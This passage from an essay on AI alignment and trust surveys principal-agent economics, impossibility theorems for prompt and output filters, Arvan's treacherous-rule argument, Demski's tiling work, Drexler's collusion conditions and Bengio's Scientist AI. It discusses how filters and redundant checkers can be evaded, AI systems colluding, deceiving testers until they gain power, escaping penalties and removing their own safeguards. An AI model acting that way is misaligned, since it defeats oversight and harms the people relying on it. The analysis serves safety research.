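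A company could avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance, for instance by having a computer choose one reply in ten at random. Agarwal and colleagues instead keep adjusting both sides' rewards during training, since the balance point isn't stable. This reduced hallucinations by up to 52 per cent in a small language model that wrote code. The result is encouraging for people who hope to do without trust, but the method still depends on someone outside the game who can judge the results.

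Agents in a group may also withhold effort that would benefit them all. Suppose two agents split their joint output equally, and each can make an effort that costs it 6 and adds 10 to the total. Each would receive only 5 from its own effort, so neither makes it, even though both would be better off if both did. The economist Bengt Holmström proved that when effort is hidden and the team must share out exactly what it produces, no sharing rule generally fixes this. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the team may need monitoring, penalties or someone who keeps what is left after the others are paid.

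Weak penalties are the most serious problem for advanced AI. A developer can retrain a system, restrict its access or shut it down only while the developer remains in control. If cheating would let a system escape every penalty, F is zero and even certain detection won't deter it. This is the loss of control that Carlsmith's Safety condition rules out. To prevent it without trusting the system, people would have to make the attempt impossible or stop it before it succeeds.

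### Is AI risk an agency problem?

The economist Robin Hanson used research on delegation to argue that some fears about AI are exaggerated. He was responding to a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI gets much better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure, such as profits or fewer reported crimes, than at pursuing what people really want. In this scenario, systems that seek influence may also spread, because they do well on whatever tests people set. Eventually people lose the ability to steer society, perhaps after many automated systems fail at once.

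In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson treats this as a claim about agency rents. An agency rent is the extra an agent earns because its principal can't see everything it knows and does. If a mechanic would do a repair for £100 but charges £130 because the customer can't judge the work, his rent is £30. Hanson thinks it plausible that these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If so, when AI made the work twice as valuable, the rents would double, and people would still gain overall.

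Hanson adds that researchers have found many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but that greater intelligence isn't one of them. The standard models assume perfectly rational agents and typically find modest rents. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers would do worse with cleverer ones. He thinks anyone who considers AI a special case should have to show why.

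Christiano replied in the post's comments that the standard models make the principal perfectly rational too. A principal who can't follow an agent's reasoning is much like one who lacks the agent's information, so a gap in intelligence should cause similar losses. He also argued that the young monarch loses out when a neighbouring kingdom gets much cleverer advisers. To keep up, the monarch has to leave more and more decisions to their own advisers.

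Christiano's argument applies even if AI systems earn only ordinary rents. They could build up wealth and influence over many years and only later use them in ways that people dislike. People might be richer than ever and still have little say over the future. Models of agency rents measure what the agent gains from the job, but not what it does with those gains afterwards.

Hanson answered that some models pair a perfectly rational agent with a less rational principal, and that these don't show huge extra rents. But there are very few such models. Economists more often study the opposite case, such as a sophisticated firm dealing with a naive customer. Results also vary a good deal with the details of the task. Rents tend to be higher for complex work, which is harder to monitor, and lower when several similar agents compete for the job.

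Competition may not be a reliable safeguard. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score it values. The agent also values the firm's expected profit, so market prices give it some reason to do useful work. When a large loss becomes more likely, the expected return on useful work falls and the agent diverts more capacity to the unauthorised task.

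The bigger problem for Hanson's argument is that the standard models assume the principal understands the situation. A fully rational principal who expected to lose by delegating would do the job herself, so delegation can't make her worse off on average. Assuming this understanding rules out the kind of disaster that worries Christiano. If the company doesn't know that its assistant can alter customers' contact details, it won't think to penalise this, and may reward it through the survey score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models a human who can't predict how the robot will raise the proxy, and in that model the losses have no limit.

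Hanson is therefore right that intelligence alone doesn't lead to disaster in these models. But the danger of very capable agents depends heavily on whether a principal will overlook a dangerous option, and the models provide little evidence about that.

### Contracts that leave things out

Principals often overlook options, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economics for ways to cope with this. Some come from research on agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Paying a mechanic for each completed repair encourages him to recommend unnecessary repairs. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Likewise, if the support company can't reward honesty, it may do better to reward speed less.

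An economist might also suggest selling the firm to the agent, because an owner receives all the profits and so has a reason to look after everything that affects them. For AI, this would mean giving the system the true objective, which nobody can write down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, in which a system that labels photographs could also be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalised for bad publicity. This might help, but each measure is another proxy for the true objective.

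Their main proposal is AI that fills gaps in its instructions much as law and custom fill gaps in a contract. A robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room would knock over a vase later placed in its path, because its reward concerns only boxes. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but if she broke this one, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel guilty.

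The example partly supports each side of the debate. Payment and the threat of dismissal work on selfish people, as do the penalties in the moral-hazard inequality. Guilt works even when nobody is watching, so it is much closer to trustworthiness. The example doesn't show how much of the worker's care comes from guilt and how much from these incentives.

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, the robot would have to work out what the community would say about the case in front of it, because norms depend too much on the situation to be programmed in as a list. A broken vase may not matter if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but it may matter more than anything else in the room if the vase is sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need to draw on outside judgment of this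 kind.

Language models trained on human writing already contain much information about such norms, but they may not act on it when the reward favors breaking those norms.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe a possible way to tell aligned systems from others. The economist Michael Spence showed that a degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing, if able people find it easier to get. Similarly, a misaligned system loses more than an aligned one when a human overrules it, so a willingness to ask for guidance might reveal good alignment. But a system could fake this by asking only when it expected the human to agree. The signal would have to depend on what the system asked about as well as how often it asked.

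### What the models take for granted

All these models assume an agent with a definite goal that it pursues competently. The robot in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* always gets as close as it can to the maximum of its proxy. A real system may never get that far, in which case the worst results won't occur. But the robot also never lies about the state of the world or resists an update, so the model leaves out some of the behaviour people worry about most.

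The moral-hazard models assume that penalties matter to the agent. A fine clearly affects a person, but it is less clear what would count as a penalty for a language model. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, without implying that the model thinks about rewards. In that sense, a penalty is a change to the model's weights. Once a company deploys a model with fixed weights, detecting misbehaviour doesn't by itself change what the model does next. Deterrence would work only if the model had already learned to behave differently when detection was likely.

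Contract models also usually assume that somebody can observe enough to enforce the terms. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly for AI agents, because these agents act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. Methods designed for employees may therefore not transfer easily.

Finally, the models assume that the agent's goals conflict with the principal's, so they can't show how often this is true of AI systems or whether those systems respond to checks as a selfish agent would. Only evidence about actual systems could show either, even if LaCroix was right that the alignment problem and the principal-agent problem have the same formal structure.

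## What mathematics says about checking a system and about trusting one

The economic models take the chance of catching a dishonest agent as given. When the agent is a computer program and another program checks it, mathematicians can say something about how high that chance could be. They have also studied when one reasoner is justified in trusting another whose decisions it can't predict.

### No checker is right about every program

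No program can read the code of any AI system it is given and always report correctly whether that system will ever do harm. If someone built such a checker, an opponent could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program deletes a customer database if the checker reports that it is harmless, and stops without doing anything if the checker reports that it is harmful, so the checker is wrong in both cases. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop running.

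The result still allows a lot of useful checking. It doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "don't know", and engineers can write programs simple enough to verify. A checker can also find out what a program does with one input over the next thousand steps by running it in isolation for that long. But the company can't have a checker that gives a correct answer for every program, every input and all future time.

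### What a filter can miss

Companies often put filters around a language model instead of trying to verify it. A prompt filter reads a user's request and can block it before it reaches the model. An output filter does the same with the model's answer before it reaches the user. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied whether such filters can make an untrusted model safe. They assume that the people who build a prompt filter can query the model as often as they like but can't inspect or change its internal workings. The filter also has to let ordinary requests through, because blocking every request would be safe but would make the model useless.

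Their main theorem covers prompt filters that run much faster than the model. Filters are normally this fast because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and the company would then have to ask whether it could trust the filter. The theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model, and some source of harmful prompts for that model, such that no filter of this kind can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

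The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and his colleagues introduced in 1996. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, and extra computers working in parallel don't help. In the best-known version, the solver squares a number repeatedly, and each step needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker knows two secret prime numbers that provide a shortcut. If such puzzles exist, a program with enough time can discover things that a faster, weaker program can't. Ball and colleagues use this to construct a case in which recognising a harmful prompt takes more computation than the filter can do.

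Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers assume they do because nobody has found a fast way to solve them on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could break the best-known version, but researchers have recently built others that may resist quantum attacks.

Ball and colleagues also prove related results for other filters, some under weaker assumptions. In the table, a filter is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size.

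| Filter | Filters the result covers | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompt filter, when the model cooperates with the attacker | All efficient filters | Standard encryption methods are secure |
| Output filter | All efficient filters, even ones that run for longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
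| Filter that rewrites prompts | Efficient filters limited to certain edits | Some hidden watermark survives those edits |

Output filters have more information than prompt filters, because they can read the answer. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their concern is harder cases, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. They prove that for any model there is another of about the same speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. They compare this standard to nature, where the harm becomes apparent only after somebody has acted on the answer.

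These theorems concern the worst case. They establish that some model defeats the filter and, for filters on outputs, that it does so under a standard of harm chosen for the proof. They don't show that filters fail on the models companies now use, or on harms that are easier to recognise, such as insults. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, for example, somebody stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical.

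A worst-case result matters more when someone is looking for the worst case. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, even though no known method quickly finds the best route on every possible map. They can do this because nobody designs road networks to defeat them. But an attacker, or a capable model with bad goals, might search for cases a filter can't handle. So we can learn little from the theorems about how often filters miss ordinary misuse, but they are a good reason not to depend on a filter alone against an intelligent adversary.

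Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". The first claim is right if "safe" means guaranteed to be safe whatever the model is like. The mathematics doesn't establish the second. The theorems assume that the company cannot see or change the model's internal workings, so they don't rule out inspecting the model, retraining it or limiting what anyone can do with its answers.

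The theorems support the fifth premise of the case for trustworthy AI, that nobody can fully check how a system uses its discretion. But even if the model itself has to have good judgement, the company still needs some way to find out whether it does.

### Two rules that pass the same tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no amount of testing before use could be enough to show whether a model is aligned. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie to achieve its goals. Every test before that date gives the same result under both rules. The date has now passed, but the argument also works with a later one. Arvan thinks that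 inspecting the model's internal workings doesn't help either, because researchers can observe them in only a tiny fraction of the situations the model might face.

The number of possible prompts is finite, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so he overstates it by calling it uncountably large. But there are still far too many to check one by one. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments could receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 fragments each.

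Arvan is right that the tests can't rule out the second rule, but the same reasoning would undermine almost everything people learn from experience. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the example of emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the evidence, yet nobody expects the next century's emeralds to be blue. Likewise, no record of good service could prove that a nurse isn't waiting for a certain date to poison her patients. People trust her anyway, because such a plan is much less plausible than continued good service, even though both fit her record.

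Arvan therefore needs to show that the treacherous rule is a serious possibility for AI, as well as one the tests allow. His case is stronger here than it would be for emeralds, because a system with bad goals has a reason to hide them until people can no longer stop it. Training that rewards good answers also rewards both rules equally as long as the model gives those answers. But the honest rule is simpler, and training may favour simpler rules. Finding out how likely training is to produce the treacherous rule requires experiments, not just logic.

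Random testing can still give a limited guarantee, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem does. If a support assistant passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from its normal work, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the assistant fails on fewer than one such task in 1,000. But the guarantee doesn't cover situations outside that work, such as an opportunity to disable the company's monitoring.

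Arvan concludes that people can get adequate behaviour from AI only the way they get it from one another, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But his own argument also applies to this remedy. A model that responds to the threat of punishment in every test might have learned to obey only while someone can punish it, in which case deterrence would fail once nobody could.

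### Checking an answer can be easier than finding one

Ball and colleagues' filters have to evaluate any output from the model, and Arvan's tester has to predict what the model will do. But a company can make its task easier by asking the model only for answers that the company knows how to check.

Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. Trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions. If a known liar claims that the answer is 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms it. For numbers several hundred digits long, finding the factors can be beyond any existing computer, but a laptop can check proposed factors in a fraction of a second. The multiplication would also expose a wrong answer, whatever the liar's motives.

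Finding a mathematical proof may take years, but a simple program can check each step if somebody writes the proof out in enough detail. Some practical problems are similar. Drawing up a timetable that never puts a teacher in two rooms at once may be hard, but checking a finished one for such clashes is easy. This asymmetry between finding and checking is the best mathematical reason to think that people could use an AI system more capable than they are without trusting it.

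Where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, a weak checker can safely use a strong system's answers. This also weakens one of Ball and colleagues' arguments, which is against using a safer AI to guard a more powerful one, as Yoshua Bengio proposes with his "Scientist AI". They argue that a guard that could do the job would have to be about as capable as the system it guards, so people might as well use the guard instead.

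The asymmetry has limits. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that the product is 8,051, but it doesn't show whether revealing the factors is a good idea. Some encryption depends on keeping the factors of a large number secret, so a correct answer could let a thief read a bank's messages. Whoever sets the task has to include everything that matters in the check, and for most work nobody can write all of that down, so the check is another proxy for what matters.

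Some answers are hard to check. Finding one counterexample is enough to show that a plan is harmful, but showing that it is harmless requires ruling out every way it could go wrong, and there may be no short proof of that. Time-lock puzzles depend on a similar imbalance, but it works against the checker, because one party can quickly create a puzzle that takes the other a long time to solve.

A company can respond by refusing any answer that doesn't come with a proof it can check. This doesn't contradict the theorem about output filters, because the company doesn't try to distinguish harmful answers from innocent ones that lack a proof. It rejects both, so it loses a lot of good answers.

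The support desk shows how large this sacrifice can be. The company could let its assistant issue only refunds that an ordinary program confirms against the order records. That would work well because the rules for refunds are clear. It could also limit the assistant to 50 replies that a manager has approved. But the assistant could still mislead a customer by choosing the wrong one, such as sending "This purchase is not eligible for a refund" to somebody who is owed one. A program could catch that mistake from the records, but it would have more trouble deciding which of two accurate replies would help a worried customer more. For such choices, the company has to rely on the assistant's judgement or do without it.

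### Which properties would an agent keep?

People who can't check each decision may have to approve the decision-maker in advance. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project description, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asks when one agent is justified in trusting another, starting with the case where the second is a modified version of the first.

Demski calls the first agent the predecessor and the second the successor. A set of properties "tiles" if a predecessor that has them won't remove them from a successor that also has them. Suppose the support assistant refuses to lie to customers and can rewrite its own code. If that refusal tiles, neither the assistant nor any later version will write a version that lies. If it doesn't, the assistant might be honest when the company tests it and later rewrite itself into one that lies.

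Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that developers of highly intelligent AI agents must both include safeguards from the start and ensure that the system has no motive to remove them, whether by changing its own code or by manipulating people. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he writes that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, people are "effectively in a fight with it". He therefore wants safeguards that preserve themselves, even in systems that aren't meant to modify their own code.

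An encouraging earlier theorem, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), shows that under certain assumptions a designer doesn't need to penalise an agent for every change it makes to itself in order to prevent dangerous ones. The idea is that an agent can judge possible futures by its current goals. If the assistant wants customers to get honest advice, it has a reason not to rewrite itself to want high survey scores, because customers would then get worse advice. The theorem assumes that changing the agent's code doesn't affect what the agent later observes, and it doesn't cover changes somebody else makes to the agent's goals.

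But an assistant that wanted high survey scores would have the same reason to keep wanting them. Tiling can preserve bad goals as well as good ones, and an agent that avoids changing its own goals may also want to stop its developers from changing them. Demski therefore also wants to study whether an AI will interfere with human decisions, which he treats as a model of corrigibility.

Tiling also rules out some ways of making decisions. Suppose a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers her a lift for £100, payable in town. The driver is an excellent judge of character and won't take anyone who would break the deal. A traveller who always does whatever is best from that moment on would refuse to pay in town, because she would already have had the lift. The driver realises this and leaves her behind. If she could rewrite her own mind in the desert, she would become someone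 who keeps such deals, so her way of making decisions doesn't tile.

*Understanding Trust* concentrates on updateless decision theories, a family that handles this case better. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned which situation it was in, so it pays the driver and doesn't need to rewrite itself. Demski says that tiling rules out most existing decision theories, although the updateless ones have problems too.

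### The obstacle that Löb's theorem creates

Researchers first studied tiling with formal logic. The discussion forum LessWrong includes a June 2013 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky in its list of posts called *tiling agents*. Early researchers found, surprisingly, that an agent relying on proof has trouble approving even an exact copy of itself.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that uses T and follows the same rule. Before it does so, it has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will act only on a proof, so for every action the successor might take, it needs to establish the following:

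If T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

This looks obvious to anyone who believes in T. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove a statement of this form only if it can already prove the second half by itself. In symbols:

if T ⊢ (Prov(P) → P), then T ⊢ P

Here P is any statement, Prov(P) means that T proves P, and ⊢ means "proves". If T could prove the implication for every P, it could prove every P, including 0 = 1.

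Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P" but doesn't prove P. Add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system is consistent because T doesn't prove P. Since the enlarged system assumes P is false, it can prove that T doesn't prove P, and therefore that adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

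The agent could still approve its successor by working out every action the successor will take and proving each one safe, but that would defeat the purpose of building something faster. The agent could also hand over to a successor that uses a weaker system, if T can prove that the weaker system is sound. But that successor would face the same problem with its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

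*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a way around the problem that forbids the second agent to act. It can only prove theorems and report them to the first agent, which makes the decisions. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. The first agent then considers one theorem at a time instead of approving all the second agent's future judgements, much as the person with the two factors only has to check a multiplication. But the second agent can no longer make decisions for itself, which is most of what people want from an agent.

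Löb's theorem applies to agents that demand a proof covering every decision. It doesn't show that the successor is unsafe, or that nobody could have good reason to trust it. People trust their own future judgement without a proof that it is sound. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he has lost interest in modelling trust as a demand for proof, because results based on probability may be strong enough. He would prefer to prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, prove that those properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and then see what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

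### Reasoners with limited time

A theory of trust based on probability needs to cover reasoners that can't work everything out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't, because it treats a reasoner as certain of every logical truth. For example, it assumes a reasoner already knows whether the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is a 7, but a person who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give this a probability of 10 per cent.

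Demski uses a model called logical induction, which his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, developed for such cases. It works like a market in which traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays £1 if its statement turns out to be true, so its price can serve as a probability. Prices must be set so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Suppose shares in "this digit of pi is a 7" kept selling for 30 pence. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who kept selling these shares would make an average of about 20 pence on each, and the total profit would grow without limit. The rule forbids this, so the prices must eventually become more accurate.

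"Eventually" is a serious limitation because the condition sets no deadline for the prices to be good. A reply in the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators* warns that any interesting learning system would take too long to converge. A company deciding whether to trust an assistant next month can't rely on a guarantee that applies only in the long run.

Logical induction has an important advantage over an earlier model, which used reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let an agent foresee the result of any computation, including its own. Oracles make trust easy, since anyone can trust an agent whose every action they can foresee, but nobody can build one. The harder problem, which Demski calls Vingean reflection, is trusting an agent without being able to work out in detail what it will do. People face this problem with any AI system that knows more than they do.

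### What Demski has proved so far

Demski's results are modest so far. In 2024 he hoped to improve on a colleague's "limited tiling result" for agents that use logical induction. *Understanding Trust* sketches "basic tiling results" for agents that choose actions by their expected benefit, under several versions of updateless decision theory. These results assume that an agent's self-modifying actions form a separate class and have known, certain effects. Demski dropped this assumption in a 2025 paper, in which any action might disrupt the agent's own computation and the agent has to estimate how likely that is. This is more realistic, since a real system could damage itself while doing something else, but Demski considers the paper only an incremental improvement.

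The 2024 paper also had a fairly light review. It came out of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers assigned reviewers at random from among the people who had submitted papers. Reviewers often judged work outside their expertise as a result, although the organisers thought the overall quality was good. Readers therefore have less reason than usual to assume that a specialist has checked the paper's proof.

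The larger problem is how much these agents differ from the AI systems people use. Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers could completely solve the open problems about logical induction and tiling and still not learn much about when humans can trust AI. The results mainly concern AI systems that trust other AI systems, and they assume that the system's values are precisely fixed. He hopes to extend the theory to AI that serves people who are unsure of their own values, or several people who disagree. He suspects the first extension will lead to a clear solution to corrigibility, but had not worked it out.

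*Seeking Collaborators* comes close to stating the case for trustworthy AI, because Demski describes alignment, from this perspective, as the study of how to build trustworthy systems. But he doesn't use the failures of proxies to argue for this view. He mentions proxies only to suggest that AI should optimise an imperfect one "softly", for instance by choosing at random among good options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

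His more recent work is about when humans should trust AI. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of his research for people applying to work with him, he says that he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He wants to represent human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and AI progress with another, and find out when the first should trust the second. He accepts that nobody can prove absolute safety without assumptions. He aims to state the assumptions a safety argument needs and connect them rigorously to its conclusion.

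A successful theorem would therefore give conditions under which people are justified in trusting a system. Somebody would then have to show that a particular language model meets them. Developers produce these models by adjusting billions of numbers until the answers improve, and don't design them to satisfy a theorem. If the only evidence were the model's behaviour in tests, Arvan's two rules would be a problem again, because a model might meet the conditions only until people started to trust it. In another version of his description for MATS, Demski makes the related point that observations of intelligent agents are harder to generalise, because such agents can break an otherwise reliable pattern, often on purpose.

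Such a theorem could still make checking easier. People checking whether a system deserves trust now have to look for any sign of bad behaviour in any situation, and they can't tell when they have looked enough. A short list of sufficient conditions would give them something definite to check, and developers could try to build systems in which those conditions are easy to confirm. Demski doesn't yet have such a list for any real system, and says that tiling theory is still far from offering developers advice that isn't obvious.

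## Designs that aim at safety from untrusted parts

Demski asks when people could trust a single AI system. Other researchers try to make that question less important by combining untrusted AI systems into an arrangement that is safe as a whole. The engineer Eric Drexler argues for this approach in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He holds that aligning a superintelligent AI entity is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

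### Splitting up the work

Drexler thinks it is unnecessary because nobody has to build such an entity. People can instead divide a large task into four roles. Suppose a city wants to protect itself from floods:

- **Proposing.** Several AI models compete to write plans and to criticise one another's plans.
- **Choosing.** The city council picks a plan, with help from AI advisers that compete to point out problems.
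- **Executing.** Specialised agents do the work in small steps, such as ordering steel, each with a budget and a deadline.
- **Overseeing.** Other AI systems monitor spending, progress and compliance with regulations, and report to people who can revise the plan.

Drexler calls this an agency architecture, with "agency" here meaning an organisation. The planning models get their goals from a prompt, and people discard most of what the models write. He thinks corrigibility is less of a problem because any sensible plan already includes ways to revise it. The planners also have to write the plan down, since other systems will carry it out. In online discussions, Drexler accepts that people may not be able to follow the messages that planning models exchange while they work. He relies on people and critics being able to examine the finished plan.

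The proposal doesn't depend on weak AI. In a post on "open agencies", Drexler says that dividing labour doesn't imply dividing competence, so a model of any ability could fill any role. He accepts that a single agent is fine for some jobs, such as driving a car, but building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long time, and organisations already split up such work.

Drexler argues that aligning a superintelligent entity would not be enough, because the people who deploy AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. Even if every careful developer knew how to build well-behaved AI, someone else could build something dangerous. He therefore wants people to use advanced AI to design and deploy defences before dangerous systems appear, though he admits that this may take more coordination than people can easily achieve.

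Defence may also be slower than attack. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, gives the example of an AI that secretly prepares and releases a contagious virus. Friendly AI might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing could take months or years. Drexler's plan requires defenders to prepare for such attacks in advance, but he hasn't shown that they can prepare for every kind.

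Drexler still calls further progress in alignment "extraordinarily important", partly because better-aligned AI is more useful. His architecture also assumes components that usually do roughly what people intend, though it relies on many systems to a limited extent instead of trusting one completely.

### When would AI systems collude?

AI systems that review other AI systems' plans offer no protection if they secretly cooperate with the planners. Drexler first answered this objection in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder, and argues that designers have practical reasons to choose the second set.

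| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Practical reason to choose the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals improve the answers |
| Collusion works even if some systems refuse | Collusion fails unless every system joins | Any one critic can expose a misleading answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposed tasks anyway |
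| Free communication | Few and narrow channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | Fixed models with no memory of past problems give stable results |
| Every system knows the circumstances | Systems lack this shared knowledge | Developers train each system on what its own task requires |

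Repeated decisions help colluders because each can reward or punish the others for what they did last time. If a critic sees each planner only once and can't tell who the others are, it can't make a deal that depends on later rewards or punishments.

Suppose a conspiracy fails if any member exposes it, and each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. With three members, the conspiracy survives 73 per cent of the time; with twenty, 12 per cent; and with fifty, 0.5 per cent. But if the members are copies of the same model, they may all make the same decision. The conspiracy then survives 90 per cent of the time, however many copies there are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this case particularly important, because copies of a system, or a system and its improved successors, are likely to share goals.

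Critics of Drexler doubt that his conditions would stop systems much cleverer than people from colluding. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating, each could predict how the others reason and cooperate whenever it expected enough of them to do the same, possibly without exchanging any messages. Drexler replies that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that dismissing a promising approach would take "something like a theorem". He has a point, since his critics haven't proved that collusion is inevitable. But anyone who relies on the arrangement needs evidence that it works, and he hasn't proved that collusion will fail. His case is strongest for many different systems that know little about one another, and weakest for one planner and one critic.

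It is also uncertain whether designers will naturally choose the safer conditions. Companies like to have several critics, but running twenty copies of one model is cheaper than training twenty unrelated models. Agents that remember earlier work and share notes are also more useful on long projects. In July 2026, a large group of agents coordinated in ways nobody had authorised. Designers may have to maintain Drexler's conditions despite commercial pressure.

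### Three checkers with the same blind spot

AI systems can also fail together without colluding. Suppose three checkers examine every flood plan, and each misses 10 per cent of the faulty ones. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest using the same calculation for redundant sensors in a self-driving car, or for several models that look for malicious inputs. They note that the calculation requires the sensors or models to fail independently.

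Now suppose that 5 per cent of faulty plans have a flaw that none of the three can detect, perhaps because all three learned from the same outdated soil surveys. Each still misses 10 per cent of the other faulty plans independently. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1 per cent

| Checkers | Faults missed if mistakes are independent | Faults missed with a 5% shared blind spot |
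|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Out of 10,000 faulty plans, three independent checkers would miss 10, but three with the shared blind spot would miss about 510. Adding seven more checkers with the same blind spot would reduce the number missed by less than 2 per cent. A single check of a different kind, such as new soil samples, would cut the 510 roughly in half if it exposed half of the shared faults. The case for relying on many untrusted checkers for safety therefore depends mainly on how much their mistakes differ, which researchers can measure in real models.

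This calculation assumes that faults arise by chance. A planner that was trying to get bad plans approved, and knew about the outdated surveys, could put every fault where the checkers would miss it, and all of its bad plans would pass. Average miss rates are therefore a poor guide to how well checkers would do against deliberate deception.

Adding checkers also blocks more good plans. If each checker independently rejects 5 per cent of good plans, and one objection is enough to stop a plan, three checkers block 14 per cent of good plans and ten block 40 per cent. In Drexler's architecture, people can overrule mistaken objections, but they have to tell which ones are mistaken.

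### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio proposes building a powerful AI that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only actions would be to report probabilities. The city could ask it how likely a barrier was to fail in a storm, and the AI would have no preference about whether the barrier held.

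*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in three stages. First, developers label the training data. If an engineer wrote "this wall is safe", the data record only that the engineer made this claim, leaving open whether the wall is safe. Measurements and checked proofs can count as facts. The labels are meant to stop the system from copying what people say, including the goals and deceptions in human writing.

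Next, developers train a Predictor to estimate the probability of any statement given these data. They never reward it for what happens after people see its predictions, because such rewards could teach it to influence events, for instance by giving answers that make the world easier to predict.

Finally, ordinary code decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor itself to estimate p, the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer, and q, the probability if it withholds it. It blocks the answer if

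ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) > α

where α is a limit that people choose. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the left-hand side is about 2.3, so the code would block the answer under a limit of 1 but release it under a limit of 3.

The Predictor might still turn out to be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at any point in training,

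probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

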